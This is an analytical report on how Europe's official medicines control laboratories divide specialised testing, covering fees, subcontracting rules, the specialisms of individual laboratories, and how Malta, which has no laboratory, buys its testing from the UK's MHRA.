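Most of these criteria favour laboratories that already know the molecule. This helps produce a reliable method, but it also gives laboratories with early experience more experience and makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. The rotation rule counteracts this, but it applies only "where possible". A smaller laboratory's best chance may be to become the second tester, since the scientific advisor can involve it in developing the method and the two can agree to share the fee.

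Under the timetable, more than two years can pass between choosing a laboratory for a specialised test and testing the first market sample. The EDQM confirms the laboratory that will act as scientific advisor by November of one year. That laboratory then has until February two calendar years later to study whether the common method works on every brand. The final protocol is due that August, and the laboratories test the market samples in the first half of the following year.

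Some testing happens outside these programmes. The national experts who lead the assessment of an application can ask for laboratory tests before approval. They can name a laboratory in the request, and the EMA may help them find one.

### A shared database for jointly authorised products

Jointly authorised products have no equivalent of the EMA's yearly list. EDQM's *Co-operation in Post-marketing Surveillance of Mutual Recognition / Decentralised Procedure Products* describes the scheme as voluntary. Each state decides which products from its own market to test, using the shared database as a guide. The EDQM launched the database in July 2007, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing through enhanced work-sharing*.

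Laboratories divide the work through many individual decisions. Suppose the same brand of blood pressure tablet is sold in Denmark and Portugal, and the laboratories in both countries consider it worth testing. If the Portuguese laboratory enters the product in the database first, the Danish laboratory can test something else and read the Portuguese result. If testing the tablet requires an instrument that neither has, one of them can send samples to a laboratory that has it.

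This arrangement is flexible and needs little administration, which suits a market with thousands of generic medicines. It also lets a small laboratory build a speciality by repeatedly choosing the products it is good at testing. But no laboratory has to test a product that all the others have passed over. The temptation to wait for somebody else, which Olson and Zeckhauser found in military alliances, is therefore stronger than in the central programme, where every product on the list is assigned to a laboratory.

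### When a laboratory may send a test out

A laboratory that has most of the skills for a job but lacks one technique can subcontract that test to another laboratory and include the result in its own report. When Denmark instead sends a whole product abroad, the foreign laboratory reports the results in its own name.

EDQM's *Externally Provided Products and Services* is the network's guidance on using outside providers, especially for testing. Clause 6.6 of ISO/IEC 17025, which has the same title, covers this subject for all testing laboratories. Under that clause, which qm-dag's *6.6 Externally Provided Products and Services* reproduces, a laboratory may only use outside services that are suitable for the purpose. It must therefore set criteria for choosing a provider, check the provider against them and keep records. *A11/2023* (2023), from the Finnish accreditation service FINAS, adds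 that when the provider is in another country, the laboratory must also make sure that the work meets the customer's needs and any national requirements.

Official laboratories often help each other informally, and the network's rules allow this. EDQM's *Annex 2 to the OMCL Guideline Externally Provided Products and Services* includes a model contract but allows for work that may not need a formal one, such as a test to confirm an earlier result. Laboratories should always have some written evidence of the conditions, even if no one is paid. Emails, letters or a record of a telephone call are enough.

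ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to tell its customer which tests it wants to subcontract and to get the customer's approval. The laboratory is responsible for everything in its report, including the subcontractor's results, except information that the customer supplied.

The rules are stricter in the programme for centrally authorised products. EDQM's *Centrally Authorised Medicinal Products Product Testing Framework Co-operation Agreement*, a contract with the Czech medicines authority that ran from 2019 to 2024, allowed the Czech laboratory to subcontract individual tests only in exceptional cases and with the EDQM's prior approval. It could not subcontract the testing of a whole product. The EDQM chose laboratories for their expertise, so it had good reason to object if one accepted a product and sent the difficult tests elsewhere. The restriction also stops a laboratory from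 appearing to have a skill that it borrows from another, which would make the network's records overstate the number of independent centres.

### Who pays and who can refuse

| | Batch release | Centrally authorised products | Jointly authorised products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the laboratory | The company, with the EDQM's help | The EDQM | Each state that decides to test |
| Legal basis | Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC | Regulation 726/2004, then contracts | Voluntary scheme |
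| Who acts on a bad result | The releasing laboratory refuses the certificate and alerts the network | The EMA coordinates the response | National authorities |
| Who pays for the test | The company, where the state charges a fee | The EMA, through the EDQM | Presumably the state that tests |

Of the duties in the table, only recognition in batch release directly binds one state to another's laboratory work. Article 114 allows a state to test batches but does not oblige it to, so a government could in principle rely on other countries' vaccine laboratories indefinitely without offering any testing in return.

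Regulation 726/2004 has a similar gap. It requires the EMA to coordinate the scientific resources that member states make available to it and to request tests from official laboratories, but the EMA cannot coordinate a laboratory that a state has decided to close.

In April 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing both laws. The EDQM's 2024 procedure and the Czech contract are based on the older laws, so neither shows what the replacements would require. A change to Article 114 would matter most, because the market for specialised vaccine testing depends on one certificate being valid everywhere.

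Under the Czech contract, the EDQM sent the laboratory a purchase order for each job, with a form giving the product, deadline and fee. The laboratory accepted by signing and returning the form, which suggests it could also decline. If it ran into difficulties, it had to say so without delay, and the EDQM could appoint another laboratory while testing was under way. The EDQM could withhold up to half the fee for a late or poor report. Either side could end the whole agreement with two months' notice.

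The laboratory received a modest fee of €2,900 for a chemical product or €6,600 for a biological one. For biological products, it could receive up to €3,400 more to cover exceptional costs such as unusual reagents. The 2023 list contained 17 biological medicines for human use. If two laboratories tested each of them at the standard rate, the fees for the whole EU would have come to about €224,000 (17 × 2 × €6,600). With the full supplement in every case, they would have come to €340,000, still less than the €500,000 a year assumed earlier for a single team and its equipment. That assumed figure is invented, but the true cost would have to be several times lower for these fees to pay for even one team for each of the main biological techniques.

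The EMA's money helps pay for an extra job in an existing laboratory, but somebody else has to pay for the building, the instruments and the staff between jobs. Batch release fees can cover part of this in laboratories that handle many batches. The 60-day limit for releasing a batch starts only once the laboratory has the samples, the records and any fee due. The European Commission also supports the network financially, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA INF 15* (2018), but that money is for shared activities, not each laboratory's budget. For most specialised work, the home government probably pays the largest share of the fixed cost, and it decides each year whether to continue.

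## Which laboratories test what in practice

Companies can use the EDQM's contact list to find out what each laboratory is able to test. The laboratories' annual reports, notes from the network's meetings and records of joint studies show what they actually test. These sources suggest that many laboratories do routine chemistry, and that the number falls quickly as the tests get harder. According to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, 28 laboratories reported results for jointly authorised products in 2023, while only 11 belonged to the network's working group on gene therapy.

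### Named specialisms

Some laboratories stand out for their work on a class of product, others for a technique or for expertise in an unusual problem. Many of the examples below come from notes that Taiwanese officials took at the network's annual meetings. 鄧 and 侯 attended the 2025 meeting, and *參加「2024 年歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)暨歐盟生物藥品官方批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (許, 岳 and 范, 2024) describes the 2024 meeting in North Macedonia.

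| Split | Speciality | Laboratory | Evidence and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product class | Vaccines | Norwegian Medical Products Agency | 174 batches tested in 2024; its range includes tuberculosis, meningitis and rotavirus vaccines | 鄧 and 侯 |
| Product class | mRNA vaccines | BASG, Austria | New cell test tried on six batches (reported 2025) | 鄧 and 侯 |
| Product class | Immunoglobulins | Swissmedic, Switzerland | About 800 batches a year (reported 2025) | 鄧 and 侯 |
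| Product class | Blood products | Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany | About 480 batches checked in 2024 for a contaminant that lowers blood pressure | 鄧 and 侯 |
| Product class | Oral rabies vaccines for animals | PIWet-PIB, Poland | Talk on heat stability (2026) | PIWet-PIB |
| Technique | NMR | ISS, Italy | 70 vaccine batches in 2023 and 2024 | 鄧 and 侯 |
| Technique | Cell assays | Danish Medicines Agency | Potency tests on centrally authorised products (2025) | Danish Medicines Agency |
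| Technique | High-resolution mass spectrometry | Danish Medicines Agency | Six suspected illegal products (2025) | Danish Medicines Agency |
| Technique | Potency of flu vaccine and a clotting factor | RIVM, Netherlands | Organised both proficiency tests in 2023 | 許 and colleagues |
| Expertise | Gene therapy | Working group of 11 laboratories | Met in Copenhagen in 2023, hosted by the Danish agency | EDQM |
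| Expertise | Falsified medicines | CVUA Karlsruhe, Germany | Confirmed falsified Ozempic (2023) | EDQM |
| Expertise | Illegal "smart drugs" | Sciensano, Belgium | Reported on a joint study of samples from 2020 to 2024 | 許 and colleagues |

The table lists work that laboratories chose to present or publish, so it certainly leaves out some specialisms. Other laboratories may have the same skills as those listed.

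In 2022 the ISS, Italy's national health institute, took over a manufacturer's NMR method for measuring O-acetyl, a small chemical group, in a vaccine. Its results over 70 batches were consistent. But the instrument is expensive to buy and maintain and needs experienced analysts, so few laboratories have one, and a breakdown could delay release. Another laboratory that releases the same vaccine told the 2025 meeting that it uses a different technique. As a backup, this has one advantage over a second NMR machine, because a flaw in one method would probably not affect the other.

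Austria's laboratory has tested mRNA vaccines in living cells, which batch release does not require. Its staff add the vaccine to the cells, wait 24 hours and measure how much of the viral protein the cells have made. This shows whether the vaccine works in a cell, while measuring RNA content gives only indirect evidence. All six batches tested passed, but in 2025 the laboratory had not yet validated the method.

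Laboratories can also share specialist knowledge without exchanging samples. When the Swiss laboratory replaced its unreliable protein test for immunoglobulins, it started from a method that Italy's ISS had published in 2023. It then calculated a correction factor for albumin, which absorbs much less ultraviolet light than immunoglobulin. The Swiss laboratory still tests its own 800 batches.

Cell assays are harder to transfer between laboratories. In 2024 a German laboratory described a project on antibodies against CD20, a protein on certain white blood cells. The project involved three official laboratories and seven products from five manufacturers. To settle on one method, the laboratories had to choose among seven written procedures, four cell lines and two test-plate layouts. 許 and colleagues note that the test is not routine and that its reagents are expensive and sometimes hard to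 get. Repeating this work in every country would make little sense.

### The Danish laboratory in 2024 and 2025

For Denmark's middle-sized laboratory, the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025) and its successor give comparable figures for two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 39 | 34 |
| Finished products called in | 201 | 229 |
| Controls | 574 | 486 |
| Jointly authorised products sent to other laboratories | 11 | 6 |
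| Studies in that year's programme for centrally authorised products | 4 | 2 |
| Such studies continued from the year before | 3 | 2 |
| Suspected illegal products tested | 6 | 6 |

A control can be a laboratory analysis, a review of documents or a labelling check, and the agency gives extra weight to products that need more than three controls. In 2025 the laboratory had five fewer people and called in more products, but carried out fewer controls. It had closed its radiopharmaceutical unit at the start of that year.

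If the totals include the products sent abroad, Denmark sent away about 5% of the products it called in during 2024 and under 3% in 2025, so it tests most of them itself. It relies on the network more than these shares suggest, because it can also read other laboratories' results in the shared database and accept their certificates for vaccines. The agency does not explain why the number of products sent abroad fell from 11 to six, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

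The Danish agency checks labelling itself even when a laboratory abroad does the chemical testing. It gives no reason, but language and national rules are obvious ones. In 2024 its staff found a parallel-distributed product (bought in one EU country and resold in another) that broke the Danish rules for the "blue box", the part of the pack reserved for national information. A chemist in another country would have had little reason to notice. Labelling was also the most common source of faults in both years.

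Work on centrally authorised products comes to Denmark, where biologists test on behalf of the whole EU. They joined four studies in the 2024 programme and two in the 2025 programme. Because studies often run into a second year, they worked on seven in 2024 and four in 2025. If the 2024 list had 17 biological medicines for human use, like the 2023 one, and two laboratories tested each, there were 34 places to fill. Denmark's four new studies took about 12% of them, a substantial share for one middle-sized laboratory.

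It is hard to tell whether Denmark does as much testing for other countries as they do for it, because its agency publishes how many jointly authorised products it sends out, but not how many it tests for others. Some of its work benefits everyone. It checks draft European standards, and in 2024 it was one of three laboratories whose results set the strength of a new reference batch of filgrastim, a medicine that raises white blood cell counts.

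The Danish reports also show how a laboratory keeps up a skill for which it gets few samples. In 2024 the Danish laboratory tested how fast 13 vaginal and rectal preparations broke up, partly to use new equipment and partly to stay in practice. Six suspected illegal products a year would hardly justify a high-resolution mass spectrometer, but in 2024 the chemists also used this kind of instrument to check 17 products containing the blood pressure medicine valsartan for nitrosamines, impurities that may cause cancer. In 2025 they used mass spectrometry to look for undeclared drugs in 24 food supplements sold as sleep aids. A middle-sized laboratory can therefore keep a technique with several uses more easily than one that serves a single class of product.

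### How the gene therapy group built its expertise

Gene therapies put a working gene into a patient's cells, often using a virus to carry it. Standard tests for older biologicals don't cover these therapies well, so official laboratories had to develop methods before they could offer testing. They did this through a working group instead of giving all the work to one laboratory.

The group had 11 member laboratories in 2023 and held its thirteenth meeting that year, so it probably existed long before gene therapy became a priority for the network. It concentrated on carriers made from adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus whose own genes companies replace with the therapeutic one. Its members ran collaborative studies, in which several laboratories test the same method, and published the results for others to use.

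One study, published in October 2023, validated a quantitative PCR method that counts copies of the virus's genetic material in preparations based on AAV2, one type of the virus. Another, which EDQM announced in December 2024, validated a test that uses antibodies to count virus particles, whether or not they contain genetic material. Together, the two counts can be used to estimate the share of particles that are full. For example, with invented figures, if a millilitre contained ten trillion particles and six trillion copies of the gene, about 60% of the particles would be full. The rest would be empty shells, which can provoke the immune system without treating the disease.

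By the end of 2023, the group had also finished a white paper on the difficulties of testing gene therapies. At the 2024 meeting, the EDQM recommended further techniques for testing gene and cell therapies, such as flow cytometry, which examines cells one at a time as they pass a laser. It also advised laboratories to work together, keep training their staff and look for outside experts.

Working as a group takes more effort than setting up a single centre, because several laboratories have to learn each method. But the network gains several teams that understand the method, and the collaborative study tests whether the method works in different laboratories. The published studies don't show how many gene therapies official laboratories have tested for the market. They cover only one type of carrier, and a laboratory would need to adapt or replace the methods for others.

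### The 2021 and 2022 meetings

Specialised testing was a main subject of the network's annual meeting, held online in September 2021 with more than 500 participants from 42 countries. EDQM's *OMCL Annual Meeting 2021* (2021) reports that laboratories were facing more complex techniques that needed new and often costly equipment. Over time, the network had responded by using specialised centres and setting up working groups. Participants concluded that the network would need more capacity for cell assays. They also agreed to support independent testing of gene therapies, provided that someone paid for the equipment and staff.

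Work sharing was the theme of the June 2022 meeting in Strasbourg, which drew over 230 participants from 60 laboratories in 36 countries, according to EDQM. The theme indicates only the organisers' priorities, but the network followed the meeting with a course on cell assays for biological medicines in 2022. It also ran a course on antibodies in 2023, after earlier ones in 2018 and 2019.

Training had not solved the problem by 2024. The French laboratory told that year's meeting that there were too many biological medicines to monitor and that some methods needed specially trained staff. It suggested having only one laboratory test each product and limiting the tests to the most important properties. This would halve the number of laboratory assignments for biological medicines. It would free capacity now but leave the network with less backup later, because each product would no longer have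 a second team.

### Regional partners and the German laboratories

Participants at the 2021 meeting also heard examples of regional cooperation, which the EDQM described as helping laboratories to share work and resources locally. In its account, the EDQM did not name the countries or specify what they shared. There is little evidence that regional cooperation determines which laboratories test what.

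Other partnerships are better documented, and most formed around a shared task. Denmark, Croatia, Sweden and the Netherlands helped the EDQM run workshops on validating computer systems in 2024 and 2025. Belgium's Sciensano and Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut test the same freeze-dried vaccine, and both noticed late in 2024 that some of the powder had turned slightly yellow. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut and the Dutch RIVM took on extra testing of bulk human papillomavirus vaccine. Germany borders both Belgium and the Netherlands, which may have helped, but testing the same product is enough to explain why these laboratories work together.

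In 2024 Germany had nine laboratories with full membership and one associate, about 15% of the network's 67. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a federal institute, releases vaccines and blood products for the whole country. CVUA Karlsruhe, which examined the Ozempic, belongs to the state of Baden-Württemberg and also tests food. These two fit a pattern in which a federal institute handles biologicals before sale and state laboratories investigate products already in circulation, but the other eight may divide their work differently.

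許 and colleagues found that more than ten countries had two or more laboratories in 2024, so counting laboratories overstates how widely the network spreads work between countries.

### How concentrated the work is

The number of laboratories taking part in an activity gives a first idea of how concentrated it is.

| Activity | Laboratories | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tests of jointly authorised products | 28 | 2023 | EDQM |
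| Trial in identifying an unknown product | 28 | 2025 | Danish Medicines Agency |
| Proficiency test for hepatitis C virus in plasma | 23 | 2023 | 許 and colleagues |
| Proficiency test for flu vaccine potency | 15 | 2023 | 許 and colleagues |
| Study of illegal muscle-building and performance drugs | 14 | 2023 | EDQM |
| Tests on animals | 13 | 2023 | 鄧 and 侯 |
| Gene therapy working group | 11 | 2023 | EDQM |
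| Shared cell assay for antibodies against CD20 | 3 | 2024 | 許 and colleagues |
| Radiopharmaceutical testing | 1 | 2024 | Danish Medicines Agency |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Laboratories outside the network can pay to enter proficiency tests, so the figures for hepatitis C and flu vaccine may include some of them. The 13 laboratories that test on animals include Taiwan's. Some techniques are also becoming concentrated in fewer laboratories because they are going out of use. Between 2019 and 2023, official laboratories cut their use of mice by 15% and of guinea pigs by 46%, and some closed their animal facilities, so a country that still needs an animal test will have fewer places to send it.

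These figures also don't show how much each laboratory does. The 28 laboratories that reported on jointly authorised products completed about 1,300 projects in 2023, an average of 46 each, but a few may have done most of them. France leads in batch release of vaccines. If Switzerland's 800 immunoglobulin batches are among the roughly 11,900 batches of vaccines and blood products that the EDQM counted for 2023, one laboratory accounted for nearly 7% of the total with a single type of product.

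A few laboratories also lead the biological proficiency tests. In the 2023 and 2024 programmes, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut led four of the ten tests, RIVM led two, and the Austrian, Swiss, Italian and Portuguese laboratories led one each. Many more laboratories took part in the studies that these six prepared.

At the 2024 meeting, the French laboratory reported releasing about 1,550 vaccine batches in 2023, including about 1,050 of COVID-19 vaccine. The EDQM puts the total for COVID-19 vaccine across the whole network at about 320 that year. The two figures can't be counting the same thing over the same period, so they are not a sound basis for calculating France's share. Even in a consistent count, a batch of a few thousand doses counts the same as one of a million. Six countries have tried counting doses as well, and in 2025 the network asked all its batch release laboratories to do so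 for a year. It plans to present the results in 2027.

Laboratories can release fewer lots without losing skill. The network released over 1,700 lots of COVID-19 vaccine in 2022 and about 80% fewer in 2023, which the EDQM attributes to the end of the pandemic. In a crisis, readiness can matter more than volume. According to *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*, the laboratories were ready to release the first batches of each vaccine when the EU authorised it.

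All these figures cover only tests that were performed. By the end of 2023, the database for jointly authorised products held more than 17,800 records from 37 laboratories, but it would have no result for a product that every laboratory passed over because the test was too difficult. To find such gaps, someone would have to compare the records with a list of all the products on sale and the risks of each.

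It is just as hard to tell from activity counts how many tests sharing has avoided. If each of the 1,300 projects in 2023 concerned a product sold in ten countries, sharing would have avoided nine repeat tests per product, or 11,700 in all, only if all ten countries would otherwise have tested it. Most of them probably would not have, because no laboratory can test everything. The benefit might therefore be wider coverage, with no fall in the number of tests. Measuring it would require an estimate of what each country would have tested alone, which can't be derived from an activity report.

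### Small laboratories with a speciality

Norway is the best evidence that a small laboratory can supply a speciality to others. Its laboratory has 22 staff and did some of its vaccine testing in 2024 in cooperation with the World Health Organization. It also released 188 vaccine batches and 343 blood product batches to the Norwegian market that year. 鄧 and 侯 do not say how many of the blood product batches it tested itself, but it could use other countries' certificates for them. A laboratory this size can contribute a great deal in vaccines if it doesn't have to test every blood product its country uses.

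North Macedonia's laboratory is slightly larger, with about 27 staff in 2024, 13 of them analysts, but its work is much broader. It tests imported products, active substances, and medicines before and after approval, and takes part in joint surveillance and reference standard studies. At the 2024 meeting, its chemists also shared with the network a way to test the blood thinner rivaroxaban using ethanol instead of the toxic solvent acetonitrile. On a standard index of environmental harm, the score fell from 2,366 to 483 for the test that measures the amount of active substance, and from 986 to 485 for the impurity test.

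Other laboratories can copy that method, but they are less likely to send North Macedonia their samples. Norway's vaccine certificates are valid across the EU, whereas North Macedonia is outside both the EU and the EEA and is not part of the restricted networks. This difference in market access probably matters more than the difference of five staff, though Norway also has more money and long experience with vaccines.

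## How states with little or no laboratory get medicines tested

Malta is the only EU state without a laboratory in the network, and it has bought its market surveillance tests abroad for more than a decade. The Malta Medicines Authority's *2012 Annual Report* records that the authority sent 50 medicines that year to an unnamed contract laboratory in another country. By 2018 the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), was doing the tests, and it was still doing them in 2023. Malta may also have used other laboratories, since *Feasibility of an official medicines control laboratory* (Gatt Baldacchino, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Malta, refers to European laboratories in the plural.

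### Fewer samples, more alerts

The authority's annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Medicines sampled | Who tested them | Quality alerts received | Recalls that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 48 from pharmacies, 2 centrally authorised | Contract laboratory abroad | 124 | 7 |
| 2013 | 8 types | Contract laboratory abroad | 164 | 14 |
| 2018 | Not stated | MHRA | 184 | 3 |
| 2019 | Not stated | MHRA | 184 | 1 |
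| 2020 | Not stated | MHRA | 272 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7 | MHRA | 335 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 | MHRA | 489 | 5 |
| 2023 | 4 national, 2 in a European programme | MHRA for the national ones | 519 | 5 |

The drop from 2012 may be smaller than it looks, because the 2013 figure counts types of medicine and the authority took several samples. The fall over the decade is still large. Denmark has roughly ten times Malta's population, but its laboratory called in 229 products in 2025, nearly 40 times as many as Malta sampled in 2023.

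A shortage of staff doesn't explain the fall. The Malta Medicines Authority's *Annual Report 2022* lists 36 employees at the end of 2012 and 117 in 2022. Much of the authority's effort goes into other kinds of regulation. Its *Annual Report 2023* records that inspectors visited 24 factories outside the EU that year, a record number, and that Malta led 50 completed approval procedures for jointly authorised products. The foreign inspections bring in revenue, whereas market surveillance tests cost money. Malta has in effect specialised in inspecting factories and assessing applications, and buys in its testing. This choice fits Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage quite well, although the authority doesn't explain it in those terms.

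Testing four medicines is unlikely to find a failure. If Maltese samples failed at the network's 2023 rate for jointly authorised products, 3.4%, a plan of four would have a 13% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 81% for a plan of 48 (1 − 0.966⁴⁸). At four a year, Malta would find a failure about once every seven years. Choosing medicines by risk should improve these odds, but probably not enough to make up for the smaller plan.

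Malta relies far more on alerts about defective medicines and factories that break manufacturing rules. In 2023 its medicines authority investigated about ten alerts a week. Only about 1% led to a recall in Malta, presumably because many of the products were never on sale there. Such alerts let a small state that sells the same medicines as its neighbours benefit from their testing without sending any samples. They give less protection against problems specific to its own market, such as poor storage in a local warehouse.

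Malta can also let a medicine onto the market without a marketing authorisation if there are exceptional public health reasons and no other way to supply it. It approved 368 requests to do this in 2021, 783 in 2022 and 983 in 2023. These medicines may be good, but they would be sensible candidates for a larger sampling plan.

### A contract that outlasted Brexit

The UK left the EU in January 2020, so the MHRA's laboratory can't take part in the network's restricted EU programmes. Malta was still able to send it samples, and did, because a state doesn't need an EU rule on recognition to act on a test it commissioned itself.

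The MHRA is also a practical choice for the Maltese market. Only 26.5% of the exemptions approved in 2021 were for medicines from EU countries, and the Malta Medicines Authority says Malta still relies on supplies from the UK. It suggests this is because EU companies may have little interest in such a small market and because British packs are already labelled in English. The MHRA probably holds the dossiers for many of these British products, which would make them easier for it to test than for a laboratory in Portugal, for example.

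The arrangement leaves Malta dependent on one foreign agency, outside the EU, for both routine and urgent tests. The authority describes it each year in only a few sentences, without giving the price or the contract terms. It is unclear how quickly the MHRA must report, whether Malta's samples have any priority, and how much notice either side must give to end the contract. These terms would matter a great deal if a suspect medicine turned up while the British laboratory was busy with a crisis in the UK.

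### The case for a Maltese laboratory

Malta's government decided to look for an alternative to foreign laboratories. Its 2021 budget provided for improving the national laboratories, including facilities for testing the quality of medicines, and the medicines authority took on setting up an official laboratory. That year the authority carried out a preliminary feasibility study and a needs analysis with a cost-benefit study. It expected a local laboratory to help with the consequences of Brexit, give faster and cheaper results than foreign ones, and provide technical expertise in new fields.

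The argument about speed has some support. The authority did not close its 2021 sampling plan until 2022, or its 2022 plan until 2023, so some results may have taken months. A wait of that length matters little for a routine check on a tablet with a three-year shelf life, but it would be far too long for a medicine suspected of harming patients.

In *Setting up an official medicines control laboratory*, a master's dissertation at the University of Malta, Mina (2022) also favours building a Maltese laboratory. Mina developed a questionnaire on equipment, skills, staff and finances, which six experts validated and the EDQM sent to 71 official laboratories. Mina also reviewed the authority's needs assessment and cost-benefit analysis, and annual reports from existing laboratories. The dissertation concludes that building one would be feasible and beneficial, and would make testing cheaper and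 faster. The laboratory would serve private companies as well as the authorities, and could take on work that Malta had missed, such as batch release of COVID-19 vaccines.

Gatt Baldacchino looked more closely at what such a laboratory would need. After a literature review, Gatt Baldacchino visited official laboratories elsewhere in Europe and the laboratories of certified medicine manufacturers in Malta, and found a shortage of technical staff. The third phase of the study combined a focus group with a questionnaire for the Maltese government's existing testing laboratories, designed to identify gaps that a new laboratory could fill. The government laboratories reported shortages of technical staff, expertise and money, and gaps in accreditation.

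These findings suggest that the planned laboratory would be hard to staff, because it would have to compete with the existing public laboratories for the same few analysts or recruit abroad. Gatt Baldacchino still recommends ways to set it up. The laboratory would do testing for other public laboratories, in Malta and abroad, to make fuller use of its staff and equipment, and would train scientists.

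Neither dissertation is fully independent evidence. Mina relied partly on the authority's cost-benefit analysis, so the favourable verdict partly repeats the authority's. Gatt Baldacchino presented a related conference poster, *Challenges in establishing a sustainable official medicines control laboratory in a small member state* (2023), with Louise Grech and Anthony Serracino-Inglott. Serracino-Inglott is the authority's chief executive, and by late 2025 Grech directed the department in charge of the laboratory project. If anything, these ties make the shortages more believable, because people close to the project had little reason to exaggerate them.

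### Would there be enough work?

With so few samples, a Maltese laboratory would probably cost more than a contract. On the invented figures used earlier, €500,000 a year for a team and €500 in materials per sample, testing six medicines a year would cost about €84,000 each. The EDQM paid its Czech contractor €2,900 per chemical product. At that price, six tests would cost €17,400, and a Maltese team would need to test about 210 samples a year to match it. The MHRA may well charge more than the Czech fee, but even at ten times that fee, Malta would need 18 samples a year, three times as many as it took in 2023.

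The laboratory would therefore depend on outside work, and COVID-19 vaccines were probably never a realistic source of it. A new Maltese laboratory would have competed with established ones such as the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut for manufacturers' business, and most of the work would have disappeared when the pandemic ended. Mina is right that Malta missed this opportunity, but a laboratory built to test COVID-19 vaccines would have needed other vaccines to test by its second or third year.

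Private customers could add to the workload, as Mina suggests, but they create a conflict of interest. A laboratory that relied on companies' fees for half its income might find it harder to fail their products.

Medicinal cannabis looks like a better speciality for Malta. The authority had approved 34 cannabis-based products by the end of 2023, and five of its 17 inspections of local manufacturers and importers that year were at makers of cannabis products. Testing these products involves measuring their active compounds and checking for pesticides, heavy metals, bacteria and fungi. This is mostly chemistry and basic microbiology, so it needs no cell assays, and the same instruments could test ordinary tablets. Researchers linked to the authority were studying laboratory methods for cannabis in 2021. Other countries might not send their samples, but Malta would start with local demand and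 some knowledge of the product.

So far the laboratory has only been studied. The authority was still working on the feasibility study in 2023, and Malta had no laboratory in the network in March 2025. The authority's newsletter for the last quarter of that year, *The MMA* (2025), covers courses, health campaigns and a staff event but does not mention a laboratory, which is weak evidence that none had opened.

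### Small states that test at home

Cyprus is also a small island state in the EU, but it tests medicines itself. Its State General Laboratory has controlled them since it was founded in 1932, according to its report for 2019. It belongs to the health ministry and had 19 laboratories and five support units in 2022. Five of the 19 laboratories tested consumer products, including medicines, cosmetics, children's toys, textiles, adhesives and thermal paper. The five ran eight surveillance programmes that year, one more than in 2019, according to the State General Laboratory.

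Cyprus can therefore spread its fixed costs over many kinds of product. A chromatograph used to detect banned substances in a face cream can also measure the active substance in a tablet, and the accreditation staff can serve all 19 laboratories. Gatt Baldacchino's proposal for Malta to share a laboratory among public bodies relies on the same reasoning. The Cypriot model works less well for specialised biological tests, because toys and adhesives do not need cell assays. Cyprus also built its laboratory over 90 years, starting long before it could rely on a European network. Malta would have to justify a new one when it can already buy tests elsewhere.

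Small EU states can have their own laboratories. By Miquel's count, Luxembourg and Estonia were both represented in the network in March 2025, and Luxembourg's population is not much larger than Malta's. But membership is a poor guide to how much a laboratory tests, and a Luxembourg or Estonian laboratory might still send its harder samples abroad, as Denmark does.

A small state that wants a laboratory could copy Cyprus's general model or the narrower model of Norway, a larger country whose small laboratory concentrates on vaccines. The general model suits a country with little money and varied needs. The narrower model requires customers abroad and years of experience with the product, and Malta has neither for vaccines.

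### What a state still has to do itself

A state that contracts out all its testing still has to choose the medicines, take the samples, understand the results, challenge any that look wrong and act on the rest.

Choosing samples well takes knowledge of the local market. In 2012 the Maltese authority picked 48 medicines by risk from community pharmacies. The following year it took most of its samples from a government medicines store, according to the Malta Medicines Authority's *2013 Annual Report*. A store supplies many patients at once, so finding a defect there could protect many people, while a medicine from a pharmacy shelf has been through the whole supply chain, including any exposure to heat during delivery. The MHRA could advise on which active substances are prone to defects, but it would know much less about which Maltese wholesaler has trouble with its refrigerators.

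The state's own inspectors are the obvious people to collect samples. The Maltese authority takes samples during inspections and from the market. It oversees 253 pharmacies and 109 wholesalers, brokers and importers of active substances, so its inspectors regularly visit places where medicines are kept. They also have to store and ship the samples properly, because if a sample gets too warm on the way to Britain, the laboratory may report a fault that the medicine didn't have in Malta.

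Reading a test report takes someone who understands specifications and test methods. Malta has no laboratory, but it has such people because it assesses companies' data on quality when it leads joint approval procedures. But knowing the dossier is not always enough. The Danish chemists discovered that a company had doubled its solvent only when they tried the approved method. A Maltese assessor would have depended on the British laboratory to notice the discrepancy and mention it.

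The ability to challenge a laboratory's result is probably the hardest to maintain. Suppose the laboratory reports that a blood pressure tablet contains 93% of the stated dose, below the 95% limit, and the company insists that the result is wrong. The authority needs an analyst who can examine the raw data, a contract that gives access to them, and ideally a second laboratory to repeat the test. The network's guidance on outside providers helps with the contract, but the authority still has to find the analyst.

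Malta does have some people with the right background. The authority's list of publications for 2021 includes a study that its chief executive co-wrote on how acidity and solvent affect the separation of cannabinoids, and the University of Malta has a pharmacy department that works closely with the authority. Chemists at local manufacturers also have relevant skills, but the authority could hardly ask one company to judge a rival's product. A state in this position could keep one or two experienced analysts on staff and send them to work in the contract laboratory for a few weeks each year. That would cost far less than a laboratory and give the authority someone who knows how the tests are done and what tends to go wrong.

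Each state has to do its own enforcement because enforcement rests on national law. The Malta Medicines Authority reports that its work in 2019 included seven enforcement cases and five court sittings at which its employees appeared as witnesses. In 2023 it had five cases and no sittings. These cases arose mainly from complaints, so they can't show how a Maltese court would treat a foreign test report. A defence lawyer might want to question the analyst who did the test, and the authority would then need the MHRA to send someone or provide a statement that the court would accept.

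A recall also leaves patients without their medicine, and a small market may have few substitutes. After an international alert in July 2018 about contaminated valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, the Malta Medicines Authority answered more than 200 queries and worked with the health authorities to bring in alternatives. The authority says it also helped to get famotidine onto the Maltese market in 2020 as a substitute for ranitidine, a stomach medicine that had been recalled. Even when a foreign laboratory does the testing, a country needs local staff who know the suppliers and stocks to find a replacement.

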